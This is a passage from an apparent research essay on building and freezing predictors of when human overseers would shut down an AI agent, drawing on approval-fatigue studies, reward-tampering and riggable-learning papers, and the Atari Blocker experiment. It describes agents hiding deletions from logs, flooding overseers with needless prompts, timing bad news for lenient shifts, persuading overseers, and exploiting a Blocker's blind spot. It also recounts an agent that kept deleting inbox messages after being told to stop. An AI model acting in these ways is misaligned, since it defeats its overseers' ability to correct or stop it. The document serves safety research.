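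In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), three language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer agreed only moderately about which of 125 coding actions were risky. Their kappa was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Because the reviewers were language models, this is weak evidence about people.

A baseline can be correct even when overseers disagree. If a third of them would stop the agent, and nobody can tell which overseer will be on duty, then 0.33 is the correct estimate. Problems arise when the agent knows who is on duty and the predictor does not. Suppose the day overseer would stop the agent after a full report with probability 0.90, and the night overseer with probability 0.10. A predictor that averages them returns 0.50. During the day, the agent may then withhold enough information to reduce its chance of shutdown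 from 0.90 to 0.49. At night, even a fully honest agent fails the test.

A predictor given the shift schedule estimates the chance of shutdown at 0.90 for the day shift and 0.10 for the night shift. It also reveals when an agent is delaying bad news until the night shift, because waiting lowers the chance of shutdown by up to 0.80.

### Overseers who stop looking

The largest body of data on approvals comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before running most commands. In August 2026 the company made an automatic check the default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

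Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not show that people are careless. To test attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). The automatic check, a classifier built on a language model, blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

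Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where they had no code or data of their own to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Developers may well take more care with their own projects, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of the rate in normal use. The decline over a session is more likely to appear there too, since it fits what people report about themselves.

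Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approve by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. The user's review was part of the cause in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do, with some reports involving both. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues showed that what overseers see matters, as well as how tired they are.

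Approval logs alone cannot show whether overseers were satisfied with an agent's work or not paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that people who disagree with an agent less and less often may be giving in to it rather than responding to better work. It suggests planting known errors and counting how many the overseers catch, much as Anthropic did. Without such checks, a predictor trained on the logs would treat approvals given out of fatigue as real approval.

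### From refusing a command to shutting an agent down

A permission prompt forces an overseer to decide, but usually nobody asks the overseer whether to shut an agent down, so they have to notice a problem first. Among the reports collected by Zhong and colleagues in which it was clear whether the user had noticed the harm, about one in six involved a user who noticed it late or not at all. The true share is probably higher, because undiscovered harm isn't reported. A shutdown also throws away work in progress. For both reasons, overseers may shut an agent down less often than they refuse its commands.

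Other evidence suggests the opposite. Claude Code sometimes asks users to approve a plan before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People seem to think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones, though they may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently rather than because they see danger in it. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents while the agents are working. Salerno and colleagues also warn against confusing a refusal of one action with a rejection of the agent's whole approach. Only a rejection of the whole approach resembles a shutdown, and a log of refused commands does not show which one a person meant.

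Decisions are probably easiest to predict at the extremes. Yan recounts how a safety researcher's agent began deleting messages from her real inbox. She told it to stop, but it kept going. Almost anyone would have tried to stop it, and hardly anyone would stop an agent that is making steady progress without problems. Cases in between are harder to predict, such as when an agent reports a small unexplained loss of data halfway through a long job. In those cases, an agent that wants to finish its task also has the most to gain from making a slightly better impression on its overseer.

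### A faithful forecast of inattentive people

If overseers are inattentive, an accurate predictor will give shutdown a low probability, which can make the test ineffective. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers refused about 5% of dangerous commands. If shutting the agent down is a bigger step than refusing a command, its probability could easily be below 1%. If the baseline probability is no higher than the test's tolerance of 0.01, every action passes, including disabling the off switch.

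Losing a working switch matters even when overseers are inattentive, because they may want to stop the agent later, after a colleague reads the logs or a customer complains. The baseline does not count such a stop if it would have come after the deadline.

The alternative is to predict better decisions than the overseers actually make. Anthropic's classifier suggests how different those decisions would be. It judges whether a command is dangerous and whether the user has authorised it, not how the user would answer. In the tester study, it blocked 800 commands that the human had approved and allowed 6 that the human had refused, so it agreed with the testers in 247 of 1,053 cases, or 23%. The rule "people always approve" would have predicted 86% of their decisions, although it is a worse way to judge the commands.

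Even a good classifier makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions to find commands that the classifier would wrongly allow. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught before. Across all the attacks, old and new, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this is not the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic also found that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

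Suppose a predictor of good decisions returns 0.89 in a situation where the real overseers would stop the agent with probability 0.14. If the left-hand side of the constraint still refers to the real overseers, even an agent that reports everything violates the constraint, as it would with any large overestimate. Developers can avoid this by using the same ideal overseer on both sides. The constraint then forbids anything that would make an attentive person less likely to stop the agent, such as hiding the deletion of a file.

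But that rule no longer limits how the agent treats its real overseers. An agent could send them 50 needless prompts before doing something dangerous, and the ideal overseer's chance of stopping it would not change, because an ideal overseer never gets tired. Turan simulated an attack of this kind, assuming that a reviewer becomes less reliable after a certain number of reviews. When the system referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to get a malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it referred 26%, the attack began to succeed only after about 100 harmless actions.

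A compromise is to predict what the real overseers would do with a full report, enough time and few interruptions. Developers can stage all of these conditions. The forecast applies to the overseers on duty only if they work under similar conditions, so developers would have to cap the number of prompts in the reference behaviour and treat unnecessary prompts as interference.

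## What does freezing the predictor protect against, and what does it cost?

A predictor that forecasts well when its developers finish it may still fail later, because an agent that gains from staying on also gains from a low estimate of the baseline. A low estimate can come about in five ways. The examples in the table use the agent that mistakenly deleted 200 customer records while moving a database.

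| Route to a lower estimate | Example | Does freezing close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the parameters | Training on finished tasks updates the predictor along with the policy | Yes |
| Shaping the training data | The agent hides small losses for months, and developers train the predictor on the logs | Yes, if developers gathered the data before the agent acted |
| Controlling the inputs | The agent removes the deletion from the log that the predictor reads | No |
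| Changing the overseers | The agent convinces them that lost records are routine | No |
| Seeking out errors | The agent works in tiny batches, because the predictor underrates losses spread over many batches | No |

The estimate at step $t$ is $f_\theta(x_t)$, where $\theta$ stands for the predictor's parameters and $x_t$ for the history. Freezing fixes $\theta$. The history still contains whatever the agent has done, and freezing does nothing to make $f_\theta$ correct. (Fixing $\theta$ also takes ordinary security, since an agent with write access could edit the file that stores it.)

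Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, make similar distinctions for reward functions, which score an agent's behaviour during training. In their test grid, the agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the agent can step on tiles that change which objects earn reward, so the best-scoring policy makes rocks count too and collects both. In another, the reward function's only input is a camera's image, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to the lens. Keeping the reward function fixed prevents the switching but not the taping. Everitt and colleagues set aside gaming, where the reward function scores some situations wrongly and the agent seeks them out.

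Freezing gives some indirect help when the agent changes its overseers' minds. If nothing in the records reveals the persuasion, a frozen predictor keeps returning the old, higher estimate, whereas one retrained on the persuaded overseers' decisions would lower it. If the records do reveal the persuasion, the frozen predictor's estimate falls too. Persuasion during the task then counts against the agent's tolerance, but persuasion before the task does not.

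### When can an agent steer what is learned?

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn what to aim for while already pursuing it. They call a learning process riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change what it learns on average, and unriggable otherwise. An uninfluenceable process meets the stricter condition that its result depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter.

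The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. The kind of learning process depends on what the child knows about the parents.

| What the child knows | What choosing a parent does | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Nothing: each would give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
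| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Changes the answer half the time, but not the average | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her because her answer makes banker the goal, which gives a reward of $10 - 1 = 9$, while asking the father gives only 1. Judged by either goal alone, asking the mother is a mistake, because it lowers the reward from 10 to 9 for a banker and from 1 to 0 for a doctor.

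An agent can rig a shutdown predictor in the same way if the predictor keeps learning from live decisions. By showing its mistakes mainly to the lenient night overseer from the earlier example, the agent trains the predictor to give a lower chance of shutdown, and it may accept some delay to do this.

Such an agent may also avoid teaching the predictor. Armstrong and colleagues simulated a case in which both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but an agent that asked neither was scored half on the doctor goal and half on the banker goal. The agent learned not to ask and went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct goal. A second agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would have said, earned 0.9.

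An agent can still exploit an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally earns its reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards. Each reward is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. Estimates of a baseline can likewise be right on average but useless. Suppose the baseline is 0.45 for one job and 0.05 for another, and the agent causes the two estimates to be swapped. They still average 0.25, but the agent may now conceal almost anything in the job where overseers would be most likely to stop it.

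If developers collect the data and fit the model before the agent exists, the learned function $f_\theta$ is uninfluenceable. The agent can still affect the function's output, because it contributes to $x_t$. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the choice with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward written in the envelope an hour ago cannot affect its goal. If the instruction refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the reward itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again cannot affect its goal.

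The shutdown baseline is hypothetical in this way. A frozen predictor replaces it with an estimate fixed when the predictor was trained, which is equally safe from the agent but can become out of date.

### Direct learning, and variables the agent should leave alone

Everitt and colleagues describe a different way to keep learning out of an agent's control, called direct learning. The agent aims at what the user actually wants, which it cannot observe, and treats everything the user tells it as evidence of that. Corrupting the evidence would be pointless because it would not change the target. Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, the agent's only reason to affect the user's data is to make them more informative. The data must affect the world only through the agent's own actions, they must contain no information about how the world will change, and the reward must not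 depend on them directly.

Live shutdown decisions violate privacy because a request to stop is evidence about what the overseers want but also turns the agent off. An agent that learns from such requests therefore has a reason to prevent them that is unrelated to what it would learn from them. Decisions that developers staged beforehand avoid this problem, since a verdict on another episode does not shut this agent down.

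Even a frozen predictor's estimates are no longer private if developers show them to the overseers. A low estimate on a dashboard may reassure the person on duty, which gives the agent another reason to want a low estimate. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent changes a visible reward function to convince others that it is willing to cooperate.

Direct learning also requires developers to specify how the user's words and actions relate to the user's wishes. If developers get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a correction as uninformative. A predictor of decisions avoids this problem because developers can observe decisions and check forecasts against them.

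Farquhar and colleagues propose path-specific objectives, which let the agent influence a delicate variable but remove the benefit of doing so. As in the ice-cream example, the agent scores each action as if the variable had kept its natural distribution, the values it would have taken without the agent's interference. Farquhar and colleagues treat a frozen model of someone's preferences as a special case that uses the variable's starting value to approximate its natural distribution. They recommend this shortcut only if the variable changes little.

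Within a single step, a frozen predictor meets the requirement that the estimate not depend on the action being evaluated. But at the next step that action is part of the history, so the new estimate can depend on it. A path-specific objective removes the agent's motive to change its overseers, while the shutdown constraint leaves the motive in place and limits how the agent may act on it.

Removing an agent's motive to influence a variable makes the agent safe only if the variable is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but survives clumsy handling. In their simulated recommender, which had ten types of user and ten types of article, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences drifted even under random recommendations,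 because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw.

Overseers' attention is probably unstable too. In Anthropic's study, testers refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, even though nobody was trying to tire them. Freezing the predictor cannot keep overseers attentive.

### How a frozen predictor goes out of date

A predictor frozen in January reflects the overseers, tasks and rules from when developers gathered its data. Suppose it predicts a 0.20 chance of shutdown after a full report of a small data loss, and in June a new privacy rule raises the true chance to 0.40. If an up-to-date model supplies the other side of the constraint, the agent can hide enough to halve its chance of shutdown and still satisfy the constraint. If the overseers had become more relaxed instead, even an honest agent would violate it.

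Developers can reduce both problems by using the same frozen predictor on both sides of the comparison. If the new rule doubles every chance of shutdown, the old predictor might still give 0.20 for a full report and 0.10 for a partial one, so the partial report remains forbidden. This works only if the chance of shutdown changes evenly across reports. A privacy rule makes some facts important that nobody cared about before, and the old predictor would give about the same chance of shutdown whether or not the report included them.

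*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that acting on an old record of someone's preferences can also keep those preferences from changing. In its example, an AI system can expose a user called Bob to conspiracy theories. If Bob already believes in them when developers record his preferences, the policy that scores best by that record keeps him believing and draws him back if he stops. Periodic retraining may not help, because Bob would express the same preference again once he was drawn in.

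The comparison with a shutdown predictor holds only in part. An agent constrained by a frozen predictor gains nothing by keeping its overseers from changing. But if the overseers were lax when developers froze the predictor, perhaps because a release was late, the agent is still held to that lax standard after the overseers have come to regret it.

### A predictor that changes what it predicts

Some of the change comes from the prediction itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences its own target. A bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. In their notation, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that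 its own use produces:

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here $Z$ is a case and $\ell$ measures the model's error on it. Retraining a stable model on new data returns the same model.

A version of their coin example shows how retraining reaches a stable point. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.70 if the forecast is an uninformative 0.50, and each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 0.50 adds a fifth of a percentage point to the true probability. A forecast of 0.70 then makes the probability 0.74, a forecast of 0.74 makes it 0.748, and repeated retraining settles at 0.75. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error, counting its own influence on the coin, is about 0.83, because a higher forecast makes the coin more biased toward heads and so easier to predict. The shutdown baseline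 corresponds to the original 0.70, the probability before the forecast has any influence, and neither 0.75 nor 0.83 recovers it.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example with a larger gap. A patient has a 50% risk of illness without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat in proportion to the predicted risk. A score of 30% can be stable because it leads doctors to treat mildly, which brings the risk to 30%. The score is then accurate, but it doesn't show that the patient's risk without treatment is 50%.

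For a shutdown predictor, repeated retraining on ordinary logs could be worse. If the agent always uses its full tolerance, each round of retraining starts from a slightly lower rate of shutdown, and the baseline gradually falls towards zero, just as it would if the agent reset it at every step. Eventually the predictor correctly forecasts that overseers will never stop the agent, so further retraining doesn't change the forecast, and the constraint no longer forbids anything.

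Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the error measure is smooth and strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point) and the data do not change too much when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. The error of a large neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the guarantee would not normally cover a predictor built on a language model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable point can be arbitrarily worse than the best available model. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that retraining can end at different stable points depending on where it starts.

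Freezing prevents this downward creep in the baseline because the estimate stays the same whatever the logs contain. It does not prevent the initial drop, when the actual baseline falls below the frozen estimate. The developers collected the predictor's data before any agent worked under its constraint, and overseers may check less carefully once they know about the constraint or come to trust the agent because of its full reports.

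### The case for continual updating

Many researchers who train language models regard a fixed judge as the problem. In the standard method, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and a policy then trains to score well on it. Policies learn to exploit a reward model that stays fixed, as a later section discusses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to distribution shift, in which the policy keeps changing but the reward model does not, so the reward model has to score answers unlike any it learned from.

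The reward model R2M takes as input both the answer and the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers that the policy computes while processing the answer. After each training step, R2M takes several answers to the same question, treats the one it scored highest as preferred to the one it scored lowest, and updates a small part of itself to fit that preference, without new human labels. On a test set of recorded preferences, accuracy rose from 72.3% for the original fixed model to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. The policies' win rates on a standard chat benchmark were 5.2 and 8.0 percentage points higher than those of policies trained against the fixed model. With a simpler version that updated from its own scores but did not use the hidden states, win rates rose by only 1.0 and 1.6 points.

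This is good evidence that a judge that changes with the policy can outperform a frozen one, at least at ranking chat answers. But if a shutdown predictor were built the same way, the agent's training would change both its parameters and its data, which freezing prevents. The predictor would also take the agent's hidden states as input, and training controls those directly. If some pattern of hidden states lowered the estimated baseline, training on finished tasks would reinforce it, with no human label to correct the error. Huang and colleagues did not observe their policies exploiting R2M in this way, but those policies wrote chat answers and summaries, in tasks that did not involve an off switch.

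*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested a middle course between freezing the reward model and updating it continually. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected preferences on the latest policy's answers, trained a new reward model and kept it fixed while they trained the policy against it. A much larger model stood in for the human judges and supplied the true scores. After one round, policies that had moved far from their starting point collapsed to negative true scores, but after four rounds, policies at the same distance still had positive scores. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained at the end.

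Training each new reward model on the data from every round worked better than using only the latest data or averaging old models with new ones. Restarting the policy from its original version in each round was most reliable, because a policy that continued from an exploitative predecessor often failed to recover. Developers who replace a shutdown predictor should therefore probably keep the old data and retrain the agent from an earlier version.

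However, the simulated judge never changed and the policy could not influence it, so the experiment measures the benefit of fresh labels without the risk that the agent has influenced the people who provide them. It also suggests that new data need to include the situations the current agent creates, so that the predictor can learn about them, but that the decisions should come from people the agent has not influenced.

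### What scheduled replacement would require

A schedule produces a series of frozen predictors, each in force until a set date. Medicine has the most developed theory of how to collect data for training the next one. As with QRISK3 and statins, a score refitted on ordinary records understates the risk, because doctors have already acted on the old score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a random group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors treat these patients as they would without a score, and developers train the next model on them alone. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) points out that such a model still predicts the risk under typical clinical practice.

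The patients in the holdout set go without a score that might have helped them. Under simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that with a well-chosen holdout size, the total loss grows in proportion to $N^{2/3}$ for a population of $N$. A population a thousand times larger then has only a hundred times the total loss, whereas a lasting bias in the score adds some loss for every patient. They also warn that patients who received a score but happened to go untreated are no substitute for a deliberate holdout.

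For shutdown, a holdout would be a random share of jobs in which a simple, trusted program or a human team does the work and reports everything to overseers who never deal with the agent. This would require many episodes. For each kind of situation, if the true shutdown rate is about 0.20, estimating it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes roughly 250 episodes. Estimating it to within 0.01, the tolerance used in these examples, takes roughly 6,100. A model that generalises across situations would need fewer examples of each, but it would rely on similarities that may not hold.

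The timing of replacements also needs protection. If developers replaced the predictor whenever it raised too many false alarms, the agent could cause false alarms to get it replaced. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent which takes future changes to its reward function into account may try to prevent them. An agent that plans past a replacement date could similarly try to keep a lenient predictor or get rid of a strict one. Fixed dates and a written collection procedure give the agent less opportunity to influence the replacement. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that any procedure could remove the problem, because they think a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

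Regulators of medical software have faced the same choice. According to *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020), European rules treated each updated score as a new product, while the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting developers update a score as long as they monitored its performance. The paper calls the American proposal potentially seriously flawed, because ordinary updating introduces the bias that a holdout avoids. Treating each updated shutdown predictor as a new product would likewise require someone to approve it.

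A holdout group is harder to isolate among overseers than among patients. One patient's score rarely affects another patient's heart, but overseers talk to each other, read the same incident reports and work for the same managers, so an agent that wins the trust of a whole company also influences the holdout group.

Isolating overseers also discards legitimate experience. Overseers who have worked with an agent for a year may stop it less often because they know which of its odd habits are harmless. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which version of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was too cautious to be practical, in some cases permitting only inaction. No schedule can determine which changes in the overseers are legitimate, but a holdout group of isolated overseers makes it possible to measure the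 disagreement. If they stop the agent in 30% of staged cases and its regular overseers stop it in 12%, someone has to find out whether the regular overseers know more or are paying less attention.

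## What happened when a frozen imitation of a human overseer guarded a learning agent?

The experiment closest to the proposal, reported in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), used Atari games. An agent trained by trial and error learns to avoid a disaster only after causing it, usually many times. The researchers tried to train agents that never caused one. A person first blocked the agent's catastrophic actions. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking for the rest of training.

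### Four and a half hours of human oversight

Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose an outcome in each game to treat as one. In Pong it was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting the player's own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird, it was losing a life on the first level. An overseer could prevent each of these at the last moment without being good at the game.

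Two of the authors acted as overseers, watching every frame of a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the overseer replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers stored each frame and proposed action with a label showing whether the overseer had blocked the action.

The Blocker, a small image-recognition network, learned from these labels to score how likely an action was to be catastrophic. Missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking a harmless action, so the researchers favoured a low cut-off for blocking, which they could raise until the agent could learn the game. The game then ran at full speed for 12 to 24 hours with no human watching, while the Blocker checked every action.

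The Blocker was frozen only after it had been trained on the same agent's first hours of play, so the agent had influenced what it learned. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. Once the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and for many episodes never went near the other two. The agent was only avoiding a penalty, but this kept examples involving the other two barriers out of the data. The researchers estimated that waiting for those examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right instead.

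### Two games without a catastrophe

Agents with no oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Under the Blocker, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still played well.

Another agent, which received large penalties for catastrophes but was not blocked, never stopped causing them. In Pong, this happened because the agent forgot what it had learned. Once it avoided the bottom of the screen, it no longer had the experiences that had taught it to do so. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. In a shorter conference version of the paper, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) say that the Blocker avoids this problem because it is fixed. Freezing the Blocker therefore has a benefit besides preventing the agent from influencing it.

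The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This is encouraging, but Pong is an easy case. Whether an action is catastrophic depends on the height of one paddle, so there are few situations the Blocker could misjudge. The ordinary agents also had nothing to gain by entering the forbidden zone.

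### A new way to die in Road Runner

Researchers already knew that agents playing Road Runner learn to die at the right moment, which lets them repeat part of the first level. They earn more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

The Blocker stopped the usual version of the trick, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another version, in which it moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The bird looks different in that position, which is presumably why the Blocker did not intervene. The death rate then rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

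| Oversight | Average deaths per frame | Deaths per million frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| First Blocker | 0.002 | 2,000 |
| Blocker retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 | 100 |

The average death rate of 0.002 combines a low early rate with a much higher later one. To repair the Blocker, the researchers looked through its 20,000 training frames for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained it. This cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

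The repair took little effort, which suggests that labelling mistakes had caused much of the problem. But the improved Blocker still let through about 100 deaths per million frames, and in preliminary runs, agents had found different gaps in an even earlier version. The researchers could also see each failure, because the game counts deaths. Nobody can count missed stops this way if the agent hides its mistakes.

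### How random search became exploitation

The agent's design included no information that a Blocker existed. The agent saw the game as a greyscale image of 42 by 42 pixels, while the Blocker received a colour image of 105 by 80.

Reward and chance were enough for the agent to learn a way around the Blocker. The training method makes an action more likely if it leads to more points than expected, and less likely if it leads to fewer. Most ways of dying led to a block and a penalty, so the agent tried them less often. Occasionally its random exploration took the bird to the top corner, where the Blocker did not intervene and the death earned extra points. Each time, training made that route slightly more likely, so the agent took it more and more often. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains more generally that if a penalty rules out the best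 plan, the next best may be a very similar plan that does not trigger the penalty.

The longer an agent searches, the more likely it is to find a gap. Suppose it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a particular gap in each episode. Its chance of finding that gap at least once is about 1% in 1,000 episodes and 95% in 300,000. A safety test much shorter than the agent's training will therefore usually miss the gap.

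The agent keeps exploiting a gap only if it gains from it. Deaths spiked a few times before the 16-million-frame mark, but the agent scored worse during those spikes and they passed. The deaths persisted only when the agent found a way of dying that earned points. A shutdown predictor is more vulnerable, because an agent trained on finished tasks can gain from almost any stop the predictor misses, whereas Road Runner rewards only one peculiar way of dying.

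### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

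The ratio $\rho$ was low at first because the agent kept trying catastrophic actions early in training. After 200,000 frames it had learned to avoid them, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If $\rho$ had been that high from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days without a break. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents may need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, the estimated time is at least a year.

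Imitation still saves labour when catastrophes are common early on. In Space Invaders, according to the conference version, 4 hours of labelling replaced 125 hours of supervision. But shutdowns of a competent agent should be rare. If overseers would stop it in one episode in 1,000 and need five minutes to judge each episode, collecting 120 examples of a stop would take 10,000 hours. If developers stage episodes so that overseers stop the agent one time in ten, this falls to 100 hours. Staging need not distort the estimated probabilities if developers choose episodes by what happens in them and not by what the overseers decided. In practice both totals would be higher, because 120 examples were enough only for something as simple as the height of a paddle.

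### Vetoing an action and setting a baseline

The Blocker judged one proposed action in the current frame, and its decision took effect immediately, so each catastrophe it missed went ahead. A shutdown predictor instead estimates a probability from a whole history, and the constraint uses that probability as a baseline. If the predictor misses a stop, this only loosens the limit on the agent, which does harm if the agent takes advantage of it. But histories vary far more than game frames do, so the predictor has more room for blind spots, and a baseline that stays too low can allow concealment over many steps.

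The Blocker could also veto too many actions. In Road Runner, a blocked agent had to choose again, so the researchers always allowed the action that the Blocker rated least dangerous. A shutdown constraint can likewise rule out every action if its baseline is overestimated, so it needs a similar fallback, and the reference behaviour is the obvious choice.

The target was also simpler, because anyone can tell whether the bird has died, while overseers often disagree about what should be stopped. The Atari agents also had no way to influence the person watching them. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders said that the method could still work where the overseer is part of the agent's environment, if the overseer can block any action that harms or manipulates them or their channel of communication. The shutdown constraint is meant for agents that may get past such a block.

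Saunders also said it would be better to train the Blocker before the agent's training begins, as the proposal does with its predictor. The agent then has no part in producing the Blocker's training data, but unfamiliar situations become more likely. Saunders noted that if some situations appear only late in training, developers must either keep a person watching or detect those situations and bring the person back.

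*LaND* (2020) came closer to predicting when an overseer would shut an agent down. Its network learned from tests in which a human safety overseer could switch off a mobile robot's autonomous mode. Given the camera image and a planned series of movements, the network predicted the probability that autonomous mode would be off. The robot then chose movements that kept this probability low while heading for its goal. Fewer interventions should mean better driving if the robot cannot hide anything from its overseer, but an agent that can edit its own reports could use the same kind of forecast to find which omissions would keep it running.

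### Follow-ups in small worlds and on robots

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) repeated the scheme in two simple grid worlds. The agent had to avoid fire in one and water in the other, called Island Navigation. A person blocked unsafe moves for up to 1,000 steps before a Blocker took over. The researchers compared an ordinary agent with a hybrid that first learned a model of its world and used it to plan.

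| World | Agent | Catastrophes without Blocker | Catastrophes with Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | Ordinary | 162 | 54 |
| Fire | Hybrid | 49 | 7 |
| Water | Ordinary | 188 | 157 |
| Water | Hybrid | 100 | 22 |

The Blocker helped in every case, but it never prevented all catastrophes. In the water world, a Blocker trained on 1,000 steps of model-based play caught every unsafe move in a held-out test, but the hybrid agent still had 22 catastrophes, probably because the later moves differed from those in the test. The agent gained nothing by entering the water, so these look like ordinary errors rather than exploitation. A later variant, *Look Before You Leap* (2021), trained several Blockers to measure their uncertainty (discussed in a later section).

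Recent robotics experiments also compare fixed and adaptive guards. Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, trained a module to take over when a learning robot arm stops making progress. It reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. The module learned its value estimates before the robot began training. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, argue that a fixed module becomes mismatched to the robot as the robot improves, so they train the two together. In their tests, the average success rate rose from 83.67% with the fixed version to 89.67%, and human control fell from 18.84% of steps to 0.77%. The new system also helped the robot in different ways, so updating the module may not explain the whole gain. Both systems estimate whether a task is going well, not whether a person would stop the robot, and the robot has no incentive to mislead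 them.

### No replication with language-model agents

No published study appears to have repeated the 2017 experiment with a language-model agent, by training the agent under a frozen imitation of real people's decisions to stop it. Several recent systems include parts of this setup.

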